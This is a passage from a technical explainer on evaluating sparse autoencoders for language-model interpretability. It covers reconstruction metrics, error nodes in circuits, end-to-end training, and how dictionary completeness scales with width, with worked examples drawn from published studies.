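A low FVU is neither necessary nor enough for the latents to be sufficient for the model's behaviour. Suppose a model's activation is $x = s\,u + r$, where $u$ is a direction of length 1, $s$ is $+1$ for singular subjects and $-1$ for plural ones (equally often), and $r$ is everything else, perpendicular to $u$, with a total variance of 99. The model picks its verb from the sign of $u \cdot x$. An SAE that copies $r$ perfectly and omits $u$ has an FVU of only 0.01, but $u \cdot x$ is always zero in its reconstruction, so the model can't use it to pick the verb. If the SAE instead copies only $s\,u$, the model gets every verb right, even though the FVU is 0.99.

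Real SAEs show milder versions of both cases. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 3 models, trained at three places in each layer: the output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP (the layer's feed-forward network), and the residual stream. FVU was roughly comparable across the three, but inserting a residual-stream SAE consistently raised the model's loss more than inserting either of the others. Gao and colleagues found a gap in the other direction when they let a trained TopK SAE use many more latents per token than in training. Its reconstruction error grew substantially, but the effect on the model's loss was smaller.

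FVU can also fall because its denominator, the variance of the activations, grows. If activations have more variance in larger models, FVU can improve while the error does not. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a personal research log, reports this pattern for middle-layer residual streams at fixed sparsity. It also reports that the model's behaviour was preserved less well as scale increased. This is weak evidence, and the log does not claim a scaling law.

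FVU is still useful for some comparisons. When Gao and colleagues held L0 fixed and varied only the width, reconstruction error had a clean power-law relationship with both the KL divergence and the rise in loss. Within one family of SAEs, the one with the lower error will therefore probably preserve more of the model's predictions. Comparisons between sites, models or training methods are much less reliable. In an extreme case from *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, SAEs trained on language models with random weights, which have no learned behaviour to preserve, often had reconstruction scores similar to those of SAEs on trained models.

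### What loss recovered hides

Loss recovered does measure behaviour, but on a very forgiving scale. Suppose a model's loss is normally 2.5, rises to 10.0 when researchers delete the activation, and is 2.7 when they replace it with the reconstruction. The loss recovered is then 97.3%. A much worse reconstruction that raised the loss to 5.0 would still score 67%, even though the model's uncertainty would have grown from that of a choice between about 12 equally likely tokens to that of a choice between about 148.

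How much a 0.2 rise in loss matters depends on how much training compute it took to lower the loss by the last 0.2. Suppose that, around this level, each doubling of compute lowers the loss by 0.08. A rise of 0.2 then cancels two and a half doublings, so despite the score of 97.3%, the model with the SAE inserted predicts text only about as well as one trained with 18% of the compute.

Gao and colleagues (2024) made this conversion for their SAE with 16 million latents. It scored 98.2% on loss recovered, but they found that inserting it into GPT-4 raised the loss to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. This result is for one SAE on a model that is now old, so it shouldn't be used as an estimate for current SAEs.

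Newer SAEs have similar scores. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, a page of statistics for one SAE on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, lists a loss of 2.94 normally, 3.05 with the SAE and 12.44 with the activation ablated. That is a score of 98.8%, which the page rounds to 0.99. The KL divergence with the SAE is 0.10, close to the 0.11 rise in loss, as expected for a well-calibrated model. At the invented rate of 0.08 per doubling, a rise of 0.11 would mean losing about 60% of the compute, though the true rate for this model may be quite different. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues report the rise in loss without converting it into compute.

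Each of these figures is for a single SAE at a single layer. Explaining a whole computation in terms of latents requires replacing activations at many layers, and the errors can accumulate.

### Are SAE errors worse than random ones?

In 2024, Wes Gurnee compared SAE errors with random errors of the same size in GPT-2 Small. For each activation $x$, he measured the distance from $x$ to its reconstruction, picked a random point at that distance from $x$, and ran the model on both substitutes. If the SAE's errors were harmless noise, the two should have changed the model's predictions by about the same amount. In the residual stream, the reconstruction changed them 2.2 to 4.5 times as much, measured by KL divergence, depending on the layer. Shrinkage didn't explain the gap. Gurnee called the errors pathological and worried that SAEs systematically lose something the model relies on, in which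 case reducing the reconstruction error might not help.

The comparison depends on how the random errors are chosen. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, while a uniformly random error spreads evenly over all directions, including those that barely affect the model's output. Suppose a model with 768 dimensions responds to changes in only 256 of them, and the KL divergence is proportional to the squared length of the change in those 256. A uniformly random error has a third of its squared length in those dimensions. An error of the same total length confined to them would produce three times the KL divergence, even if it were otherwise random.

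Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel tried to correct for this by generating random activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones, and moving the original activation towards them. Lee and Heimersheim (2024) point out in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* that moving from $x$ towards another activation $y$ partly erases $x$, because it adds a multiple of $y - x$, and that this erasure is especially damaging. They instead used the difference between two other activations, $y_1 - y_2$. If activations are sums of features, this difference is also a sum of features, some with negative strengths, and adding it doesn't subtract $x$.

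With this baseline, most of the effect went away. At layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, SAE reconstructions across a range of L0 values had nearly the same KL divergence as the new random errors, averaged over about 2 million tokens. At other layers, the baseline was generally closer to the SAE than uniform noise was, but the match varied considerably, and Lee and Heimersheim don't explain why. Engels and colleagues say the two replies make the effect disappear, which somewhat overstates the layer-by-layer results.

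The better baseline explains why inserting the SAE changes the model's predictions so much, but the change is just as large as before, so an SAE that was insufficient for some behaviour still is. Lee and Heimersheim's result does remove the reason to think that SAE errors are uniquely harmful for their size. They seem to be about as harmful as adding and removing a random mixture of real features, which is roughly what one would expect if the error contains real features. Gurnee's practical warning still applies, since anyone who thinks of an FVU of 10% as a little uniform noise will underestimate its effect.

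Some further evidence suggests that reconstructions lack something besides accuracy. When researchers push a real activation in some direction, the model's output often barely changes at first (a plateau), then changes faster once the push is long enough. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2 (2024)* describes artificial activations built from SAE latents, some with realistic statistics for which latents occur and how their directions relate. The realistic ones resembled the model's own activations more closely, but they lacked these plateaus. Matching those statistics was therefore not enough to produce a realistic activation, though this result is about synthetic mixtures and may not apply to reconstructions of actual text.

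### Error nodes in circuits

A circuit is a small part of a network that accounts for some behaviour. Researchers draw it as a graph of nodes and the effects between them. If the nodes are latents, the graph is incomplete, because the model also uses whatever the SAEs failed to reconstruct. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats each SAE's reconstruction error as one more node. With all the latents and error nodes included, the model computes exactly what it did without the SAEs. Researchers can measure an error node's effect on the output, but the node has no interpretation.

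They studied subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a small language model, with SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer. The errors made up 1% to 15% of the variance. In sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", the model has to match the next verb to "athlete" and ignore "managers". Marks and colleagues scored a circuit $C$ by setting every node outside it to its average value and measuring how strongly the model still preferred one verb form:

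$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Here $m(M)$ is the average preference in the whole model and $m(\emptyset)$ is the preference with every node averaged out. They started from layer 2 because earlier layers mostly handle specific words, which differed between the sentences used to find the circuits and those used to test them.

Marks and colleagues found that fewer than 100 nodes were enough for most of the model's performance, while an equivalent search over neurons needed about 1,500 to reach half. But those 100 nodes can include error nodes, each of which is a whole vector that might contain any number of features, so they also tested the circuits without error nodes. Removing the residual-stream error nodes severely disrupted the model and lowered the best faithfulness a circuit of any size could reach. Removing only the attention and MLP error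 nodes did less harm. *RelP* (2025) reports the same pattern using a different circuit-finding method but the same SAEs, so it doesn't show whether better SAEs would do better.

The difference probably arises because an error in the residual stream affects everything the earlier layers have written, while an MLP error affects only one layer's contribution. The larger rise in loss from residual-stream SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 fits this explanation.

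Marks and colleagues also ran the reverse test. Deleting just a few nodes from the circuits eliminated the model's performance, even when every error node stayed in place. The latents are therefore necessary for agreement in this model, but they are not sufficient, because the model performs poorly without the residual-stream errors.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built circuits for larger models at Anthropic using cross-layer transcoders. Like SAEs, these have a dictionary of latents and an error, but they predict MLP outputs from the residual stream instead of reconstructing an activation. When the largest transcoder's latents replaced every MLP in an 18-layer model, with no error nodes to correct them, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original model got right with less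 than 80% confidence, so the figure would presumably be higher on ordinary text, where many tokens are easy to predict.

Ameisen and colleagues add the errors back for the prompt under study when they build their circuit diagrams, called attribution graphs. This guarantees that the graph reproduces the model's output on that prompt exactly, so the match is no evidence that the latents suffice. They use two scores to measure how much the graphs depend on the errors. The completeness score is the share of input to the important nodes that comes from something other than error nodes. The replacement score, which is stricter, is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's words rather than to an error node.

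On one example prompt, cross-layer transcoders scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37. The replacement scores may differ more because the per-layer version has longer paths, with more places where an error can enter. If 80% of every node's input comes from latents or words, about 64% of the influence survives two steps back and 41% survives four. On another prompt, average path lengths were 2.3 for the cross-layer version and 3.7 for the per-layer one, which makes this explanation plausible. These scores describe influence within the graph, so a replacement score of 0.61 doesn't mean that the model would keep 61% of the behaviour if someone deleted the error nodes.

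### Training for behaviour directly

If the aim is to preserve the model's outputs, one could train the SAE to do exactly that. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, replace the reconstruction term in the loss with the KL divergence between the model's output with the SAE inserted, $\hat{y}$, and its original output, $y$:

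$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = KL(\hat{y}, y) + \phi\, \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

The model's weights stay fixed. Training doesn't reward the SAE for reconstructing parts of the activation that don't affect the output, so it can use its latents for the parts that do.

An end-to-end SAE could, however, produce the right output by the wrong route. It might exploit some operation in a later layer that the model normally uses for something else. To discourage this, Braun and colleagues trained a second version that also had to keep the activations in all later layers close to their original values. They compared SAEs at layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, whose normal loss was 3.139, choosing three that raised it by similar amounts:

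| What training rewards | L0 | Latents in use | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the activation | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Matching the output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Matching the output and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The end-to-end SAE needed well under half as many active latents as the ordinary one. At equal L0 between 50 and 300, both end-to-end versions raised the loss less than 45% as much as ordinary SAEs did. They took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train, but the extra compute doesn't explain the result, because giving the ordinary SAE a larger dictionary or twice the data made no noticeable difference. In automated scoring, the latents of the second end-to-end version were at least as interpretable as ordinary ones.

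The worry about wrong routes was justified for the purely end-to-end SAE. Its output was similar, but its activations at every later layer differed from the original ones much more than the ordinary SAE's did. The version with the extra term stayed nearly as close to the original as the ordinary SAE in the last layers, with little loss of efficiency. Its error at layer 6 was still larger, because it wasn't trained to reconstruct that layer. So one SAE can preserve the output as well as another while reconstructing the activation less accurately.

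Training an SAE on the model's output does not obviously produce latents with more effect on the model's predictions. Lee and Heimersheim pushed GPT-2's activations along the directions of latents that were not active in the passage, and measured how much the predictions changed. At an L0 of about 30, latents from the purely end-to-end SAE had the least effect of the three SAE types. This surprised the researchers, who suspect that these latents' directions are spread too evenly over the activation space. They also warn that comparing SAEs at equal L0 may be unfair, because an end-to-end SAE then preserves more of the model's performance.

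In the same experiments, extending an ordinary SAE's error raised the KL divergence about as fast as extending a random mixture of activations. For end-to-end SAEs, the divergence stayed low until the error was about 50 units long, then rose steeply. (Two real activations at this layer are about 82 units apart on average.) These SAEs have apparently learned which large errors have little effect on the model's output, up to a limit. This is useful if one only wants to reproduce the output, but deleting or amplifying latents could push the activation past that limit.

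A compromise is to train an SAE normally and then fine-tune it briefly on behaviour. McDougall and colleagues did this for some of the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs, using the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\text{MSE} + \alpha\beta\, KL}{1 + \beta}, \qquad \alpha \approx \frac{\text{MSE}}{KL}$$

where MSE is the squared reconstruction error. The factor $\alpha$ rescales the KL divergence to the same size as the MSE, so that $\beta$ sets their relative weight and the same value works across layers. Keeping the reconstruction term should limit how far the SAE can drift towards a different computation with the same output.

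### Testing a task with a known answer

Next-token loss combines the effects of everything a model does. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) instead tests SAEs on one task whose circuit in GPT-2 Small was already known. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". GPT-2 Small detects which name occurs twice and where, and certain attention heads then copy the other name to the output. The relevant properties are therefore the two names and the order in which they first appear.

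Knowing this, Makelov and colleagues could use labelled prompts to compute a supervised dictionary, with a direction for each value of each property, and compare SAEs against it. If even the supervised dictionary had failed, the problem might have been the assumption that these activations can be described as sums of directions. It did well on all of their tests, so when an SAE does worse, the problem is with the SAE.

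Their first test has two halves. For sufficiency, they replace activations in the circuit with their reconstructions and measure how much of the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" remains. For necessity, they remove the reconstruction and keep the error, replacing the activation $x$ with

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{x}] + (x - \hat{x})$$

and check whether this does as much damage as replacing $x$ with its average. Suppose the preference is normally 3.5, and 0.5 when the activation is averaged out. If it is 2.9 with the reconstruction alone and 1.1 with the error alone, the reconstruction keeps 83% of the preference, and removing it causes 80% of the possible damage. The remaining 20% would mean that the error carries some of the information the task needs.

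This test uses the whole reconstruction, so an SAE can pass it without separating the names from their order in any usable way. The second test therefore measures whether swapping a few latents can change one property, for example making the model act as if the sentence had contained a different name. For each prompt, an algorithm picks which latents to remove and which to add, without using any interpretation of them. Makelov and colleagues compare the result with inserting the activation from a prompt that has the other name. SAEs trained on the task's own sentences needed fewer swaps than SAEs trained on general web text. Both kinds did worse than the supervised dictionary, even though both had latents that people could interpret in terms of the task.

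They also found that training an SAE on reconstruction can lose a property the model needs, a problem they call feature occlusion. When an activation carried two relevant properties, SAEs tended to learn only the one with the larger magnitude, even if the difference was slight. The same thing happened in toy models. Squared error rewards an SAE for capturing whatever is large, but the model may depend just as much on the smaller property.

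### Why an average can hide a failure

Rare behaviours barely affect the average loss, just as rare features barely affect the FVU. If a behaviour depends on a fraction $q$ of tokens, and the SAE raises the loss on them by $\Delta$, the average loss rises by only $q\Delta$. For example, suppose $q$ is one in 100,000 and $\Delta$ is 5 nats, which divides the probability of the right token by about 150. The average loss then rises by 0.00005, which nobody would notice because it is about two thousand times smaller than the 0.11 that Neuronpedia lists for the Gemma 2 SAE.

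Adding more text of the same kind helps only slowly. McDougall and colleagues evaluated their SAEs on about 2.1 million tokens (2,048 passages of 1,024 tokens), where a behaviour that occurs on one token in a million would appear about twice. End-to-end training doesn't solve the problem either, because it minimises the average KL divergence, and a rare behaviour contributes as little to that as it does to the loss. To test whether an SAE is sufficient for such a behaviour, researchers have to collect prompts that produce it. McDougall and colleagues list how much SAEs miss, and how much this matters in practice, among the open problems for their collection.

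In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen and colleagues gave a model a request for malware with scrambled capitalization and spelling, which the model refused. Latents related to refusal were active at the end of the prompt, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace what in the request had activated those latents.

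## Whether a wider dictionary is a more complete one

Training a wider SAE can add some of the latents missing from a narrower one, and it improves the reconstruction of activations. But extra latents can also lower the loss by representing features the SAE already covers, so the drop in error doesn't measure how many new features it has found.

### How the error falls with width

Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many widths on GPT-4's activations, each until its loss had stopped improving, and fitted a formula for the FVU. With $W$ latents, of which $k$ are active on each token, it comes to

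$$\text{FVU}(W, k) = 0.61\,k^{0.26}\,W^{-(0.017 + 0.042 \ln k)} + 0.27\,k^{-0.085}$$

The first term shrinks as the SAE gets wider, and the second doesn't depend on width at all. For two values of $k$ the formula gives:

| Latents | First term, $k=32$ | Total, $k=32$ | First term, $k=128$ | Total, $k=128$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.220 | 0.419 | 0.159 | 0.336 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.157 | 0.356 | 0.100 | 0.277 |
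| 16,777,216 | 0.100 | 0.299 | 0.054 | 0.231 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.199 | 0 | 0.177 |

The last two rows are extrapolations. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents, but they lacked the compute to train it to convergence and left it out of the fit. Halving the first term takes about 70 times as many latents at $k=32$, and about 23 times as many at $k=128$. SAEs for larger language models also have to be wider to reach the same error, and their error falls more slowly with width.

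The researchers had expected the error to approach zero, because a large enough SAE can reconstruct any set of activations perfectly, but their fits were much worse without the constant term. They suspect that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, some of them close to noise. To test this, they trained SAEs on random Gaussian vectors with 768 dimensions, the same number as GPT-2 Small's activations. The error fell as $W^{-0.04}$, compared with roughly $W^{-0.26}$ on the real activations. At these rates, ten times as many latents would remove about 45% of the error on GPT-2 Small but only 9% on noise.

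A decline that slow is easy to mistake for a constant, so neither the second term nor the constant that Engels and colleagues fitted for Gemma 2 9B is necessarily a true floor. The second term may also come from rare features rather than noise, since a very long tail of them could produce an equally slow decline.

Gao and colleagues also warn that comparing errors across widths isn't quite fair, because a wider SAE passes more information through the same number of active latents. With 32 active latents, the choice of which ones are active can convey about 426 bits in an SAE with 131,072 latents and about 650 bits in one with 16.8 million. A wider SAE could use the extra bits to lower its error by approximating the same features more closely, without finding any new ones.

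A more direct check is to look for particular features. Gao and colleagues collected 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as identifying a text's sentiment or language, and found the single latent that best predicted the answer to each. On GPT-2 Small, wider SAEs generally did better. Leask and colleagues ran a similar test with eight datasets on their own GPT-2 SAEs and found that whether width helped depended on the dataset. Both tests cover only features that researchers thought of in advance, and those are mostly common ones.

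### How rare a concept can be and still get a latent

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. All three explained at least 65% of the variance in that layer's activations, with fewer than 300 latents active per token.

Their nominal widths are misleading, because many of the latents were dead, meaning that they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The dead share was 2%, 35% and 65%, which leaves about 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million working latents. (Only 7% of the latents in OpenAI's 16-million-latent SAE were dead, so it had more working latents than Anthropic's SAE of twice the width.)

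The paper's later edition, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), reports that whether a concept gets a latent depends closely on how often the concept occurs in the training data. Its rule of thumb is that if a concept appears once in a billion tokens, a dictionary probably needs on the order of a billion working latents before one represents that concept alone. By the same rule, the cut-off for the paper's largest SAE would be roughly once in 12 million tokens.

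Claude 3 Sonnet can name many things rarer than that. When the researchers asked, it could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. Most of those streets probably come up less than once in 12 million tokens of ordinary text, so the rule predicts that they have no latents of their own. This suggests that the dictionary is missing far more features than a look through its existing latents would reveal, though the model might represent some streets by combining more general features.

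Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, give a simple model that explains why frequency matters so much. Let $p_i$ be how often feature $i$ occurs, and $n_i$ the number of latents that the SAE devotes to it. If the features lie in perpendicular subspaces and every latent serves only one feature, the average loss is a sum over features:

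$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = W$$

Here $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on feature $i$ when it occurs. Suppose each feature is either absent or present at strength 1. A feature with no latent has a loss of 1. One latent reconstructs it perfectly, leaving only the sparsity penalty $\lambda$, and further latents don't reduce the loss further. It is then best to give one latent to each of the $W$ most common features. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the part of the loss that more latents could remove falls as $W^{-\alpha}$, which is the kind of power law that SAEs show in practice.

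In this model, every extra latent still adds a new feature. The loss falls more slowly as the dictionary widens only because the remaining features are rarer, so diminishing returns are not evidence that the dictionary is nearly complete.

The model assumes perfect training, but an SAE also needs enough data to learn rare features. Gao and colleagues trained their largest SAE on 40 billion tokens, in which a concept that occurs once per billion tokens would appear about 40 times. The number of tokens that their GPT-4 SAEs needed to converge grew roughly as $W^{0.65}$. An SAE with a hundred times as many latents would therefore train on about 20 times as many tokens, and its average latent would be active about a fifth as many times during training. Gao and colleagues note that this trend must eventually break down, because otherwise the training signal for each latent would shrink towards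 zero.

Their method of reviving dead latents may also work against rare concepts. If a latent stays inactive for about 10 million tokens, an extra term in the loss pushes it towards whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. For this reason, they describe one activation per 10 million tokens as "in some sense the minimum density", though the extra term may be weak enough to allow rarer latents. The definition of "dead" can also include latents that work. A latent that perfectly detected a concept appearing once in a billion tokens would have a 99% chance of staying inactive for 10 million tokens and being counted as dead.

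It isn't clear whether the cut-off depends on the SAE's training data or the model's. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on text similar to Claude's own training data, so a rare concept might lack a latent because the SAE seldom saw it or because the model never represented it strongly. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs on medical text, and these explained more of the variance than general SAEs of the same width on the same model, which suggests that the SAE's data is at least partly responsible. If so, researchers who care about one topic can make its concepts common in the SAE's training data by choosing text about it, which takes far less compute than training a billion latents.

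Even in a narrow domain, however, SAEs can keep capturing more structure as they get wider. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports SAEs trained on embeddings (vectors that summarise a whole text) of paper abstracts in astronomy and in computer science. The error fell as $W^{-0.12}$ to $W^{-0.14}$, depending on the field and on $k$, so each doubling of the width $W$ removed only 8% or 9% of the error. These exponents may not carry over to SAEs trained on a language model's activations on each token. But within the range tested, there was no sign that a specialised SAE reaches a natural final size.

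### Latents spent on curved features

Michaud and colleagues worry that the simple model is too optimistic, because not every feature is either on or off. They call a curved feature, such as the circles mentioned earlier, a "feature manifold", and they call covering one with many latents "tiling". When they trained ReLU SAEs on points from a circle, the loss kept falling slightly as they added latents, and it levelled off only after dozens of latents had gone into that one circle.

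Tiling matters for completeness because those latents are then unavailable for anything else. Suppose the loss on every feature falls as $L_i(n) = n^{-\beta}$. At the optimum, moving one latent from any feature to any other can't help, so the marginal gain $\beta p_i n_i^{-\beta-1}$ must be equal for all of them. This gives

$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}$$

If $\alpha < \beta$, the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to the total number of latents, $W$. If $\beta < \alpha$, it grows only as $W^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the exponent is 0.7, so an SAE with a thousand times as many latents would cover only about 126 times as many features.

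A single curved feature can take up nearly all of an SAE's latents. In one simulation, Michaud and colleagues made the most common feature a manifold and all the others on or off, with $\alpha = 0.5$. An SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, because nearly all its latents went to the manifold. These numbers fit a $\beta$ of about 0.05. The hundred-millionth latent on the manifold would then lower the loss by $0.05 \times (10^8)^{-1.05}$, or about $2 \times 10^{-10}$ in units of the manifold's frequency. The first latent on the three-millionth feature would lower it by $(3 \times 10^6)^{-1.5}$, which is also about $2 \times 10^{-10}$.

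Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real features behave like this, but some of their experiments suggest they don't. On hollow spheres, where every point is the same distance from the centre, SAEs could use at least 10,000 latents without the loss levelling off, and in 6 to 8 dimensions $\beta$ was about 0.05. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off after about two latents per dimension. The SAE had apparently learned a set of axes, with one latent for each direction along each axis. This happened with both ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs. Since features in language models probably vary in strength, this is good evidence against runaway tiling, though it comes from artificial data.

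They also looked for signs of tiling in trained SAEs. Latents that cover neighbouring pieces of one manifold should have nearly parallel decoder directions. In Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, few latents had an extremely close neighbour. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, but in the one SAE they examined closely, every such neighbour was dead. An SAE trained on Inception-v1, an image classifier, had a meaningful share of near-parallel latents, which might be tiling or plain duplicates. The check works best for manifolds with few dimensions. By a rough calculation, 10,000 directions scattered over a sphere in 8 dimensions would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.94 to their nearest neighbours, so tiling would be harder to detect.

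Estimating $\alpha$ is harder still. Michaud and colleagues ranked the latents of Gemma Scope SAEs by how often they are active and measured how steeply frequency falls with rank. The slopes on a log–log plot were between −0.57 and −0.74, which they read as an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7. This looks like a slip, because the slope in their formula is $-(1+\alpha)$, so the measured values would make $\alpha$ negative and therefore below $\beta$, whatever the value of $\beta$. A second estimate, which they call highly speculative, uses exponents from scaling laws for language models and puts $\alpha$ between 0.07 and 0.34, which would be above a $\beta$ of 0.05. Neither estimate is strong evidence, because latents may not correspond one to one with features and nobody knows the shape of most real manifolds.

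### Moving latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one

Leask and colleagues tested directly whether the latents of a wider SAE contain anything new. Their method, SAE stitching, adds a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one trained on the same activations and measures the change in reconstruction error. Let $e$ be the smaller SAE's error on some input, $d$ the new latent's decoder direction (of length 1) and $f$ its activation. Apart from a small adjustment to the bias, the squared error changes by

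$$\lVert e - f d \rVert^2 - \lVert e \rVert^2 = f^2 - 2f\,(d \cdot e)$$

Suppose $f = 2$. If the smaller SAE misses the feature entirely, its error along $d$ is also 2, and adding the latent changes the squared error by $4 - 8 = -4$. If the smaller SAE already reconstructs the feature, its error along $d$ is 0, so adding the latent includes the feature twice and raises the squared error by 4. Leask and colleagues call a latent *novel* if adding it lowers the average error and a *reconstruction latent* if adding it raises the error.

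Testing every combination of latents would take far too much computation, so as a proxy they measured the highest cosine similarity between each latent's decoder direction and any decoder direction in the smaller SAE. For SAEs on GPT-2 Small, latents with a similarity below 0.7 tended to lower the error, and those above it tended to raise it. For two Gemma Scope SAEs, the threshold was 0.4. Both thresholds were chosen by inspecting the data.

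In one GPT-2 SAE, 657 of the 1,536 latents (43%) fell below the 0.7 similarity threshold when compared with an SAE half as wide. Adding these novel latents to the smaller SAE cut its squared error by almost 10%. The larger SAE's error is 18% lower than the smaller one's, so the novel latents account for about half of the improvement. Differences between training runs can't explain most of the 43%, because only about 6% of latents fell below the threshold when Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same width.

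To finish converting the smaller SAE into the larger one, they swapped the reconstruction latents. They linked every pair of latents from the two SAEs whose similarity exceeded the threshold, then replaced each connected group in the smaller SAE with its counterpart from the larger one. These swaps almost always reduced the number of active latents. By alternating the two steps, they moved gradually from 768 latents to 12,288 through a series of working hybrids. Stitching between the two Gemma SAEs, which have 16,384 and 32,768 latents, worked the same way.

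The cosine proxy probably counts some latents as novel that aren't. Suppose a latent in the larger SAE combines perpendicular features of equal strength, each of which has its own latent in the smaller SAE. If it combines two features, its similarity to each of their latents is 0.71, just above the threshold for GPT-2. If it combines three, the similarity drops to 0.58, and the proxy would wrongly count it as novel. Measuring the change in error would reveal this mistake, so the 10% reduction is stronger evidence than the count of 657.

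Stitching shows that the smaller SAE is incomplete, because adding latents from the larger SAE reconstructs something in the model's activations that the smaller one missed. But it can't show that the larger SAE is complete, because it can't detect a feature that neither SAE has learned. It also can't test whether the widest SAE available is incomplete, because there is no larger one to take latents from. Leask and colleagues studied only two language models, and their widest SAE had 98,304 latents, far fewer than the SAEs trained on Claude and GPT-4 had.

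Their series of eight GPT-2 SAEs shows no sign of an end point either. Each doubling of the width reduced the squared error, by 18% the first time and 6% the last. If each new latent adds a rarer feature, as in the model from Michaud and colleagues, the gains should shrink like this long before the features run out.

A wider dictionary may also lack features that a narrower one has. For example, none of the nine latents for coloured shapes stands for "blue". Leask and colleagues found that some latents in their larger SAEs each closely resembled several latents in a smaller SAE, which suggests that the larger SAEs were combining features as well as finding new ones.

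### The limit of unlimited width

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, studies which dictionaries are optimal when width is unlimited. The loss has the usual L1 penalty, weighted by $2\lambda$, and decoder directions have length 1. For any finite set of activations, one of the optimal dictionaries has a separate latent for every data point.

The reason is that replacing a combination of latents with a single latent lowers the L1 penalty without changing the error, as long as there are latents to spare. Suppose two latents reconstruct a data point together, adding $v = z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2$ to the decoder's bias $b$. A single latent pointing along $v$ would give the same reconstruction with an activation of $\lVert v \rVert$. Unless $d_1$ and $d_2$ are parallel, that is less than $z_1 + z_2$, because a straight line is shorter than a route with a corner in it. This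 is why the single latent for blue squares had the lower L1 penalty earlier.

The optimum may need fewer latents than there are data points. Points on the same ray from $b$ can share a latent, with different activations, and points very close to $b$ need none. For a point at distance $r$ from $b$, the best activation $a$ minimises $(r-a)^2 + 2\lambda a$, which gives $a = r - \lambda$, or zero if $r$ is less than $\lambda$. The smallest width that reaches the optimum is therefore the number of rays from $b$ that contain a data point more than $\lambda$ away. When Dorrell trained a dictionary with 30 latents on points arranged in a flat cross, only four latents were ever active, one for each arm.

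Activations from a language model vary in thousands of dimensions, so two tokens in different contexts will almost never lie on exactly the same ray, and the number of rays should be close to the number of tokens. Dorrell derives a condition under which a locally optimal dictionary would not benefit from another latent, which is that its error must have length at most $\lambda$ on every data point. This gives a kind of stopping point, but it depends on the penalty and the size of the dataset, and reaching it does not show whether the latents match the model's features.

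Real training could fall well short of this ideal result. Dorrell assumes an encoder that can assign any latent activations to any data point, whereas an SAE must compute each latent from one dot product. The outcome is still possible under that restriction if all model activations have the same length, as they do after the rescaling that Gao and colleagues apply, because a threshold on one dot product can then single out any point. Finding the optimum is a bigger obstacle. Dorrell can guarantee that there are no inferior local optima only when the width is at least $N(N+1)/2$ for $N$ data points, which is 500,500 latents for only a thousand data points.

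The argument about lengths is also specific to the L1 penalty. As with the coloured shapes, a penalty on the number of active latents also favours combinations, but the TopK objective does not favour them once reconstruction is perfect. A dictionary can have a latent for every point only because the training set is finite. If features vary freely in strength and combination, no finite dictionary can have a latent for every activation the model might produce. The recovery theorem of Peng and colleagues concerns that case.

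At ordinary widths, the same incentive can lead a dictionary to use latents for common combinations instead of rare features. Under Dorrell's loss with $\lambda = 0.1$ and perpendicular features of strength 1, a first latent for a missing feature lowers the loss by 0.81, from 1 to 0.19, each time the feature occurs. A latent for a pair of features that already have their own latents lowers the loss by about 0.11, from 0.38 to 0.27, each time the two occur together. The pair will get the next latent if it occurs more than about eight times as often as the missing feature. In ordinary text, a great many pairs of common features would occur that much more often than a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

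## Splitting, absorption and composed latents

As an SAE gets wider or sparser, its latents tend to become more specific. A general feature that had its own latent in a smaller dictionary can then partly or completely lose it.

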